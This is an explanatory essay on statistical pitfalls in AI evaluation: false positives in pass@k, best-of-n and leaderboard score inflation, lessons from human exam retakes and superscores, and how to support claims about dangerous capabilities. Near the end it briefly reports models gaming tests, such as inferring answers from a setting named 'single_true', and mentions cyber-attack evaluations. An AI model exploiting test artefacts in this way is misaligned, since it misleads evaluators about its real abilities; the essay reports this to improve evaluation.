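| Chance that one attempt is correct | At least one answer is correct | Checker accepts at least one answer | First accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 84% |
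| 1% | 63% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 67% | 6% |
| 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |

An evaluator who trusts the checker would report the third column as pass@100. The second column shows the true pass@100, and the fourth shows the result for a user who takes the first accepted answer. The distortion is greatest on the hardest tasks, where extra attempts also look most useful.

These figures assume that every wrong answer has the same 1% chance of passing the checker. If one task in 100 has a test that accepts any answer and the other 99 tests are perfect, the average false-positive rate is still about 1%, but false successes never exceed 1% of the tasks. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the checker's errors are distributed across tasks as well as how common they are.

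Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this limit for resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They collected at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and used its original tests to accept or reject each program. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

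They also penalized false successes. If a correct program scores 1 and an accepted but faulty one scores −4, submitting is worthwhile only when more than 80% of accepted programs are correct. With those scores, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so programs accepted later come increasingly from hard tasks, where a larger share are faulty.

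In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then asked human experts to review a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two models that did the same review rejected only 24% and 13% of the last group, so a second automatic check would have missed much of the problem.

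Better models don't eliminate the checker's errors. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. If GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong and about 12% of Vicuna's. The stronger model is still the safer choice, but an evaluator can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on an older model applies to it.

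Two audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that the problem is large for current agents. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests and rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed all the original tests. The auditor counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the official fix, which may be too strict where the bug report doesn't specify the right behaviour.

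More checking helps only if the checks fail on different answers. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one barely changed the success rate on MATH-500, though it added up to 4.8 points on GPQA. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar failure with tests that a model writes itself. When the tests reflected the model's misunderstanding of the task, going from 5 tests to 30 hardly reduced the number of wrong programs selected.

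### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Even with a perfect checker, keeping the best of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score usually had some luck. If n scores have the same true average and normally distributed noise, the expected value of the highest is a fixed number of standard deviations above that average:

| Scores to choose from (n) | Expected excess of the highest, in standard deviations | If the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 1.5 points |
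|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 2.3 points |

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The best of ten runs will score about 57.7% on average, with no change in the model's ability. The noise is smaller on larger tests and on tests where the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task. The 1.5 points in the last column is the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 repair tasks.

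The calculation applies directly to sampling seeds, the numbers that start the random draws, because no seed is better than another. It also applies to combinations of choices. Testing five prompts in three harnesses with four seeds each gives 60 scores, and if the choices make no real difference, the highest score will be about 2.3 standard deviations too high. If the report describes only the highest-scoring setup, readers won't know about the other 59.

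Prompts, harnesses and model versions usually do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores and the noise are both roughly normal, the real share is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance. For example, if ten prompts have true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points and each is tested once on the 100 questions above, the winner will appear to be 8.3 points better than the average prompt, but only 4/(4 + 25) of that, or 1.1 points, is real. The evaluator is right to use the winning prompt but should not report its winning score.

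Public rankings have the same problem even if every developer submits a single honest score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much chance in which tasks a test includes inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of 50 tasks and 81 models. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 rises in the top score there in 2025 were smaller than that. The estimates don't include chance variation between runs or the effect of unpublished attempts, so the full inflation could be larger.

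### Unpublished versions on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions privately and could publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images.

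To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

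LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of spread between versions, and its own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical submissions overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help choose a version that is truly better.

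The operators are right about the simulation, but the point about noise doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who keeps the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. The size of the effect depends mostly on the number of votes. A gain of 11 points from the best of 50 implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The identical submissions had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if those are 95% intervals. With that spread, the best of 27 scores would be about 22 points too high. Luck alone therefore probably added 10 or 20 points, which is far less than 100 but enough to pass several competitors.

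Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own product.

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If Arena tested a model before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. New votes are the right remedy, but they work best when the old ones are excluded, since pooling 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones leaves about half the bias. Singh and colleagues would go further by publishing the score of every version tested and limiting developers to, for example, three versions at a time. Publishing every score would also show readers how many versions the winner had beaten, which new votes can't show.

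### The best run and the union of runs

"Best of three" can mean the best single run, or it can mean every task that at least one of the runs solved. An invented example with ten tasks shows the difference:

| Run | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 50% |
| C | 1, 2, 9 | 30% |
| Best single run | A or B | 50% |
| Union of the runs | 1 to 9 | 90% |

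The union is the pass@3, which is a fair description if a user can check each task separately and keep whichever answer works. But no run scored 90%, so the figure is misleading for work that has to succeed as a whole, such as a program whose parts must fit together. Similarly, a superscore adds up a candidate's best section scores from different sittings of an exam, and the candidate may never have achieved that total in one sitting.

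Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplorationBench*, keep the two apart. In one of their tests, a system gets a faulty manual for a small programming language and has four rounds of experiments to work out the real rules. It then answers 70 new tasks, three times each. Every system goes through the whole process three times, and its main score is the result of its best complete run, never a mixture of successes from different runs. These are the results for four of the ten systems:

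| System | Best run | Average of three | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% |

Claude Opus 5 has the best single run, but GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average. Kimi K3's best run is far better than Qwen3.8-Max's, although its average is much lower. Three runs are too few to estimate either model's average precisely, but a buyer who could afford only one run would have good reason to prefer Qwen3.8-Max.

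### Confirming the choice on fresh runs

An evaluator can remove the luck from a selected score by using one set of runs to choose and a separate set to measure the score reported. In the example with ten prompts, the evaluator would pick the prompt that scored highest, stop changing it, and run it again several times. If the average prompt scores 50%, the chosen prompt's first score will be about 58% and its average on the new runs about 51%. The 51% is the figure to report, along with the number of prompts tried.

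Rerunning the chosen prompt on the same questions removes the bias from lucky runs, but the prompt may still suit those particular questions. A claim about other tasks needs scores from tasks that weren't used to choose the prompt. Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each of their 14 benchmarks in half, picked the leader on the first half and scored it on the second. The leader's score on the first half was wrong by 2.38 points on average. In theory, halving the number of tasks makes the expected bias about 1.4 times as large, so scores on the full benchmarks should be less inflated. Splitting also makes the choice less reliable, so it works better for large benchmarks.

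The confirmation works only once. If the fresh runs score poorly and the evaluator keeps trying other prompts and confirming again until the result looks good, the fresh runs have become part of the selection.

An evaluator can also choose the number of candidates, n, after seeing the results. Sarkar and Baichoo warn that the best-looking point on a best-of-k curve is partly due to luck. For 100 questions, 6,400 answers were enough for an unbiased estimate at every k up to 64, but guaranteeing that all 64 estimates were within about three points took 192,000 answers with a standard method and 79,133 with theirs. An evaluator who needs only one value of k can pick it from the rough curve and then measure performance at that k on new answers.

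How to retest a result depends on what the evaluator selected. Fresh runs can measure a selected prompt or model version because it stays the same, but they don't reproduce a lucky run. Kimi K3's best run in *ExplorationBench* scored 79.0% and left a record of what it had learned. Giving the model that record with new questions would test whether the score holds up. Starting the exploration again would test the system instead, and the system's three runs suggest a score nearer 39%.

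## What retakes and superscores show in human testing

Exam boards and colleges had to decide which of several scores to count long before AI evaluators did, and they can check how the people they passed or admitted later performed. Their records show when a best score is misleading. Unlike models, though, people remember earlier sittings, study between them and choose whether to retake the test.

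### True scores, error and regression to the mean

Classical test theory, the usual starting point for analysing exam results, splits every result into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a candidate would get over many sittings if nothing about them changed. The error is whatever moves the score from a single sitting away from that average, such as a lucky choice of questions or a bad night's sleep. In *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, McManus and Ludka (2012) use "true ability" in this technical sense and warn that it doesn't refer to how well a doctor treats patients.

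Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. If nobody's true score changes between two sittings, the correlation between the two sets of observed scores estimates reliability. In *A Case Study*, Radunzel and Mattern (2020) report these correlations for students at one selective university who had taken the ACT, an American college admissions test, more than once. They ranged from 0.62 in science to 0.80 in mathematics, typically with about four months between sittings. The correlations are probably higher among all test-takers, because a selective university admits students from a narrow range of scores.

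Suppose an invented exam has an average of 500, a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of 0.8. If nobody learns anything between sittings, the expected score on a retake is

average + reliability × (first score − average)

A candidate who scored 700 can expect 660 the next time, and one who scored 300 can expect 340. This regression to the mean happens because people with very high scores are more likely to have been lucky, and luck doesn't carry over. In the earlier example of choosing among ten prompts, the reliability was only 14%, so most of the winner's lead disappeared on fresh runs.

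In real retakes, regression to the mean is mixed with other changes. Puddey, Mercer and colleagues (2014), in *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing*, analysed 158,909 sittings of an aptitude test for medical and dental applicants in Australia and New Zealand. Candidates who sat it at least twice rose by an average of 10.7 percentiles between their first and second sittings. Those who started in the lowest quarter rose by 16.2 percentiles, while those in the highest quarter fell by 1.4. In the nonverbal reasoning section, the lowest quarter rose by 24.8 and the highest fell by 8.5. Many of the highest scorers had probably been lucky the first time, rather than getting worse at reasoning, and they also had little room to rise. Some of the average gain may be regression too, since people who feel they underperformed have more reason to try again.

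### How much people gain from a retake

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants for jobs and courses retake a cognitive ability test. Scores typically rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation on the first retake and by another fifth on the second. If nobody else in the group retakes the test, an average candidate rises to the 60th percentile after one retake and the 67th after two.

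The size of the gain depends on the test. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) reports first-retake gains of 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations across four meta-analyses. Gains are much larger when the retake repeats the same questions. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) puts the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for an identical form and 0.22 to 0.23 for an alternate one. But if the new questions differ from the old ones only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions.

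Gains usually shrink with each sitting. Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, cite a meta-analysis in which scores rose up to the third sitting and then levelled off. Few studies include many more sittings than that, and none that they reviewed found a significant rise after the seventh. The candidates Puddey and colleagues studied stopped improving overall after their second retake.

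Scores keep rising for longer in the membership exam for physicians in the UK, which has allowed unlimited attempts since 1999. McManus and Ludka analysed 70,856 attempts at its first part by 39,335 candidates and found that, on average, candidates were still improving at their tenth attempt. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because even candidates who failed their first attempt by only one or two marks did better on their second. The average first mark was about four below the pass mark, so these candidates were above average, and regression alone would have lowered their next mark. The exam tests medical knowledge and takes place three times a year, so candidates have months to study between attempts. This probably explains why they kept improving for longer than people who repeated a reasoning test.

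### Why scores rise

Researchers usually give three explanations for retest effects. Jendryczko and colleagues set out what each would mean for the validity of the later score, that is, for how well it measures the intended ability:

| Cause | Example | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Real learning | Using the ability in the test strengthens it | None |
| Less interference | The candidate is calmer and understands the instructions | The later score is a better measure |
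| Test-specific skill | The candidate learns to rule out wrong options without solving the problem | The later score is a worse measure |

Real learning alone probably doesn't explain the gains on reasoning tests. Scharfen and colleagues note that in many studies a test's validity changed after a retest, which wouldn't happen if the ability had simply improved. They find more support for the other two causes.

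Jendryczko and colleagues tested one form of interference, anxiety, by giving people a pattern-completion test seven times. Scores rose most at the second sitting, when the effect of anxiety on the answers also fell substantially. Smaller gains continued through the fourth sitting, but anxiety distorted scores only in the first two. Reduced anxiety may therefore explain much of the first gain but not the later ones.

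Sommer and Arendasy favour test-specific skill as the explanation for practice gains. They suggest that people try different ways of solving the questions and learn which work best, mostly on questions easy enough to leave them some attention to spare. That would explain why abler people tend to gain more from practice. Puddey and colleagues' raw figures for the highest and lowest quarters don't suggest this pattern, because they include regression to the mean. The account also fits the finding that practice seems to improve a narrow skill, such as solving pattern puzzles, but not reasoning in general.

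Test-takers can also memorise questions and pass them on. Sommer and Arendasy report that leaked questions become easier, and that scores are biased if the test's designers ignore this. Some candidates then score higher, even at their first sitting, because they have seen the answers.

### Retakes and pass marks

A candidate with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three sittings (1 − 0.8³), assuming they learn nothing between sittings. Pass@3 is calculated the same way.

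Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, starts from the fact that any imperfectly reliable test passes some people who are below the required standard and fails some who are above it. Retakes reduce the false fails and increase the false passes. In the invented exam, the error at a single sitting has a standard deviation of 100 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 45 points. Suppose the required standard is a true score of 500, one candidate has a true score of 462 and another has 538:

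| Rule | True score 462 passes | True score 538 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One sitting, pass mark 500 | 20% | 80% |
| Best of three sittings, pass mark 500 | 49% | 99% |
| Best of three sittings, pass mark 528 | 20% | 93% |
| Average of three sittings, pass mark 500 | 7% | 93% |

Raising the pass mark by 28 points cancels the extra false passes, and the stronger candidate still does better than with one sitting. But if the stronger candidate can afford only one sitting, their chance of passing falls from 80% to 59%. Averaging is the most accurate of the four rules here because it uses all three results and only luck varies between them.

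Averaging scores can be unfair to candidates who learn between sittings. Suppose the weaker candidate fails, studies and reaches a true score of 538 before the second and third sittings. They then have a 63% chance of passing on the average of all three sittings, compared with 80% on the latest sitting alone, because the average includes a score from before they knew the material.

Retakes can undo much of a pass mark's effect. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* examines a medical course in which students must pass three tests and may retake each one twice. If their knowledge stays the same between attempts, 2.32% of students fall below the standard, and more than half of those eventually pass.

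Many exam boards limit the number of attempts. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties* found that, in licensing exams for physiotherapists trained abroad, Australia and Singapore allow one retake while Hong Kong sets no limit. McManus and Ludka see no rational basis for a fixed limit such as six attempts, because luck starts to help candidates at the second. A limit of six would also have stopped few of the doctors in their data, since only 2.8% of those who passed all three parts had needed more than six attempts at any one part. But they don't support unlimited attempts either, because luck plays a larger role with each one. They propose a pass mark that rises with each attempt and perhaps takes earlier marks into account, though they admit this would be hard to put into practice.

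Even someone who passes a test after an extreme number of attempts may not have passed by luck. McManus and Ludka mention a South Korean woman who passed the written part of the driving test on her 950th attempt. The test has 40 questions and a pass mark of 60%. If each question has four options, random guessing would give only about a 0.3% chance of passing even once in 950 attempts. Her scores had also risen gradually.

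### One candidate, three scores

When a student applies to college with several sets of scores, the college has to decide which to use. ACT, the organisation that runs the test, illustrated the options on an older page with the results of a student called John:

| Sitting | English | Mathematics | Reading | Science | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 19 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| June | 22 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
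| October | 20 | 23 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Best in each section | 22 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 23 |

John's score is 21 if the college uses his latest sitting, 22 if it uses his best sitting, and 23 if it combines his best section scores into a superscore. Rounding widens the gap between the first two scores, which were 21.25 and 21.5 before rounding.

The difference is usually small. In the study ACT cited, about 53% of those who retook the test had a superscore equal to their best single sitting, and about 42% had one that was a point higher. ACT still warned that superscores might overstate some students' abilities by taking advantage of lucky errors. (Since September 2025, ACT has calculated the superscore from English, mathematics and reading only.)

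### Which score best predicts college grades

Classical test theory supports that warning, because picking the highest score in each section also favors scores raised by lucky errors. In *How Should Colleges Treat Multiple Admissions Test Scores?*, Mattern, Radunzel and colleagues (2018) tested whether this makes superscores worse at predicting students' average grades in the first year of college. They used data on nearly 278,000 students at 221 four-year colleges to compare four ways of combining scores: the latest sitting, the average, the best sitting and the superscore.

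All four methods predicted grades about equally well. The correlations ranged from 0.39 for the average to 0.41 for the superscore, so these scores accounted for about 15% and 17% of the variation in grades. That difference is too small to be a strong argument for either method.

The errors were more revealing. Mattern and Radunzel (2019), in *Does Superscoring Increase Subgroup Differences?*, show how far the predictions were off for students with an average ACT score of 23, depending on how many times they had taken the test. The figures are in grade points, on a scale that goes up to 4. A positive number means that students did better in college than their score predicted:

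| Scoring method | One sitting | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest sitting | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| Average | −0.23 | −0.01 | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| Best sitting | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Superscore | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

If superscores mainly rewarded luck, students with many retakes would have earned lower grades than predicted. They earned higher grades than predicted under every scoring method. Prediction errors were smallest for the superscore and largest for the average, which works best when only luck varies between attempts.

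Luck still inflates the superscore. But students who retake the test also tend to do better in college than their scores suggest, and the few extra points they get from superscoring happen to correct for part of this. Students who took the test four or more times still did 0.19 grade points better than predicted. A college could instead use the average score and count retakes separately, which might predict grades more accurately. But applicants would then have a reason to retake the test just to raise the count, and the count would probably stop being informative.

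Mattern and Radunzel suggest that the explanation is persistence. Students who give up several Saturdays to improve a score may also ask questions in class and visit their teachers for help. This is plausible, but Mattern told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education that ACT lacked the data to settle it. She also suggested that superscores may show what students can do in each subject. Money may also be part of the explanation. In the high-school class of 2018, 60% of students from families earning more than $80,000 a year retook the test, compared with 40% from families earning less than $36,000. The number of retakes may therefore partly reflect tutoring and other support that continues in college.

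In another setting, however, *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* found that, among people with the same score on an admissions test, those who passed at the first attempt later did better academically than those who passed at the second. Whether a retake is a good or bad sign may depend on who retakes the test. In the admissions study, those who passed at the second attempt had already failed once, whereas many people retake the ACT to improve a score that is already good. In the class of 2018, students who took the ACT four or more times averaged 23.9 at their latest sitting, compared with 19.3 for those who took it once.

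ACT has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the test, Mattern and Radunzel work there, and counting the best section scores encourages students to pay for more sittings. But the finding contradicted ACT's earlier concern that superscores would overestimate achievement, and ACT changed its position after the study. Mattern and Radunzel also cite a 1986 study of the SAT, a competing test, with similar findings. The advantage did not appear in Radunzel and Mattern's later study of 118 students at one university, where the correlation with first-term grades was 0.32 for superscores and 0.34 for the latest score, a difference that chance could easily explain.

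### Cost and fairness

Even an accurate superscore can be unfair if some people can't afford to retake the test. Laura Owen, who directs a university centre on access to higher education, told Diverse that superscoring favours students with more money, tutoring and test preparation. Mattern and Radunzel report that 62% of students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree took the ACT more than once, compared with 36% of those whose parents hadn't attended college.

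But the effect on average scores was small. Using superscores instead of latest scores widened the gaps between groups by an average of 0.17 points on a scale of 1 to 36. The gap between students whose parents had the most and the least education grew from 7.0 to 7.3 points. In the 2018 study, a simulated admitted class had the same mix of gender, race and family income under all four scoring methods.

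Mattern and Radunzel argue that superscoring could even narrow the gaps if disadvantaged students retook the test more often, because most gaps shrank slightly or stayed the same among students with the same number of sittings. ACT now offers students from low-income families up to four free sittings. But that may not be enough, since 22% of students who registered with a fee waiver didn't turn up, compared with 6% of those who paid.

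*Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show how a best-score rule can be unfair and inaccurate. Students are either strong or weak, and a test that is right with probability α puts them above or below a bar. Some students can take the test only once and others twice, and the college can't tell which group a student belongs to.

Suppose α is 80%, 40% of students are strong, and half of each type can take the test twice. If students report only their best score, a strong student has an 80% chance of admission with one sitting and a 96% chance with two (1 − 0.2²). A weak student's chances are 20% and 36%, so about 68% of those admitted are strong. If students have to report every score, the model predicts that the college will consider only the first. Every strong student then has an 80% chance of admission and every weak student has a 20% chance, so 73%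 of those admitted are strong.

In the model, a college that asks for every score has reason to ignore most of them. Students decide whether to retake the test based on how they expect the college to respond, and once they have done so, a second score no longer helps the college tell strong students from weak ones.

The model and the ACT data support different rules because they describe retakers differently. In the model, ability never changes, and only the opportunity to retake separates the two groups. In the ACT data, students who retake the test do better in college than others with the same score. To choose between the rules, a college would need to know which description fits its applicants.

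### What carries over to AI models

Classical test theory suits fresh attempts by an AI model better than it suits people. The model's true score on a fixed set of tasks is its pass@1, and the error comes from chance in sampling. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, so there is no retest effect. If an unchanged model scores 45% and then 52% on two fresh runs, the rise is noise, whereas part of the same rise in a person's scores may be learning.

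AI systems can still benefit from something like practice. An agent may do better on a retry because it has seen its earlier error. When developers use the same public test for successive versions of a model, they can adjust prompts and training to suit it, and the test's questions may end up in the training data. The research on people suggests that changing the names and numbers in old questions may not remove this advantage. A better check is to compare scores on the old tasks with scores on newly written tasks of the same difficulty, though the size of the human gains can't be used to predict the difference.

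Retakes that reduce interference have a closer parallel in AI evaluation. If an evaluator fixes a broken tool or an unclear instruction and runs the test again, the later score is the better measure of ability, as it is for a candidate who now understands the instructions. Averaging the two scores would bring back some of the error that the fix removed.

The argument that retakes show persistence doesn't apply to AI models. A student's choice to give up another Saturday may be evidence of how they will behave in college, but the evaluator decides how many attempts a model gets, and a high number reflects the evaluator's budget rather than anything about the model. An agent that keeps working on a problem within a single attempt may well be persistent, but its pass@1 already reflects that.

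AI evaluations can also involve far more attempts than human exams. The ACT data has a single group for everyone with four or more sittings, and the most attempts anyone made at one part of the UK physicians' exam was 26. AI evaluators may make hundreds of attempts per task, and luck raises the highest score further as the number of attempts grows. Even if the best of four sittings were a fair measure for students, that wouldn't be evidence that the best of 200 attempts is a fair measure for an AI model.

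A superscore also combines only a few sections, each with many questions, so much of the luck within a section averages out. The union of several AI runs in effect treats every task as a section of its own. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks and makes three runs:

| What the evaluator keeps | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The average of the three runs | 50% |
| The best whole run | About 54% |
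| The best result in each of four sections of 25 tasks | About 58% |
| The best result on each task | 87.5% |

The ACT's version of superscoring corresponds to the third row, so evidence that it works for students doesn't justify reporting the fourth row's 87.5% as a model's general ability. That figure is still the model's correct pass@3.

The method that Mattern and colleagues used does carry over. They had good theoretical reasons to expect superscores to do worse than the average, and they tested this against the outcome that colleges care about. Similarly, an AI company that wants to know which coding agent will fix the most bugs without help could calculate pass@1, the best of three runs and pass@3 for several agents, then record how many real bugs each one fixes over the following months. The measure that best predicts those results is the right one for that decision, whether it is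 an average or a maximum. The company should also check whether agents that had more attempts in the test do better or worse than predicted.

Validation of this kind will be less precise for AI than for exams, because there are far fewer models than students. With 278,000 students, researchers can measure a correlation of 0.40 to within about 0.003. With 30 models, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.66, too wide to distinguish between scoring rules that perform almost equally well. Evaluators could still detect large differences, and they could learn more by predicting results on individual tasks as well as overall scores.

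A scoring rule that predicts one outcome well may not predict another. Mattern and colleagues' results concern first-year grades, and ACT's *Predicting Students' Chances of Completing a Degree* (2020) tested the same four methods separately against graduation. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a harder problem because they want to predict harm that nobody wants to see happen. They have to validate their scores against a substitute, such as success in a longer and more realistic exercise, and then argue that the substitute is close enough to the actual outcome.

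## Claiming that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability

A single good example can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. Showing that it can't requires many failed attempts and evidence that the test would have revealed the capability if the model had it.

### What one success shows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing published with the model, describes a test in which Astra searched a widely used browser for unknown flaws and built a working attack from them. This took 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the released browser's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The experts supervised the work but gave the model no ideas.

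The second attack shows that Astra can do this, but not how often it would succeed, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. Even if OpenAI had reported one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success per attempt would run from 0.3% to 45%. The attack is enough to justify stronger safeguards, but not to claim that the model is a reliable attacker.

The evaluator also has to confirm that the model succeeded by using the capability being tested. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target and was not told that only one would. Some trial versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". In a hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. The attack worked,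 but it is better evidence of Astra's memory than of its skill with unfamiliar flaws.

### What a series of failures rules out

If each attempt succeeds with chance p, all n attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^n. After n failures, the evaluator looks for the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result. The usual choice is the value at which so many failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

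(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is no more than 26%. A model at that limit would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible chance per attempt | Highest plausible chance of a success in ten more attempts |
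|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 585 | 0.5% | 5.0% |

To keep the risk over k attempts below 5%, (1 − p)^k has to be at least 0.95. Combining this with the first formula gives

n ≥ k × log(0.05) / log(0.95), or about 58.4 × k

An evaluator needs 59 consecutive failures to support a claim about one attempt, 585 for a claim about ten attempts, and 5,841 for a claim about a hundred.

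These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt rather than a hundred. Attempts that share a prompt also tend to have similar results. If the 585 attempts consist of about ten for each of 58 prompts, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction makes them equivalent to only about 585/1.9 = 308 independent attempts. The risk over ten attempts could then be about 9%.

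The bound also applies only to the task in the test. If the 585 failures come from 585 different tasks, the model could still solve one in 200 such tasks every time, and an attacker needs only one that works. If they all come from one task, they are not direct evidence about the others. The test's limits also affect the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, kept low to make models easier to compare. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

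Kaur disagrees with critics who consider clean safety results almost worthless. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without one. But a model that does so once in 10,000 prompts would get through 95% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take almost 30,000 prompts. For even rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the test further.

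### Checking that the test could have found the capability

Ten failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if the same test usually reveals that capability in a model that has it. Kaur calls such a reference model a positive control. The evaluator runs it with the same harness, prompts, limits and checker as the new model, and measures its success rate, q. If the new model were equally capable, the probability that all n of its attempts fail would be (1 − q)^n.

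Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the new model is equally likely to have or lack the capability. If the reference model succeeds 30% of the time, a capable model would have only a 2.8% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures reduce the probability that the new model is capable from 50% to about 3%. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, the same ten failures reduce it only to 47%, because a capable model would fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time.

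A high success rate on the reference model isn't enough if the test also appears to succeed on harmless models. In Kaur's invented example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one clean result divides the odds of danger by nine. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five clean results would divide the odds by less than eight. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish success rates on them.

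AISI, for example, tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent starts with some access and has to carry out a long chain of attacks. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in six. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which covers an earlier AISI evaluation, reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5. AISI's later figure is the better one to cite, but the difference of one run matters little, because three successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%.

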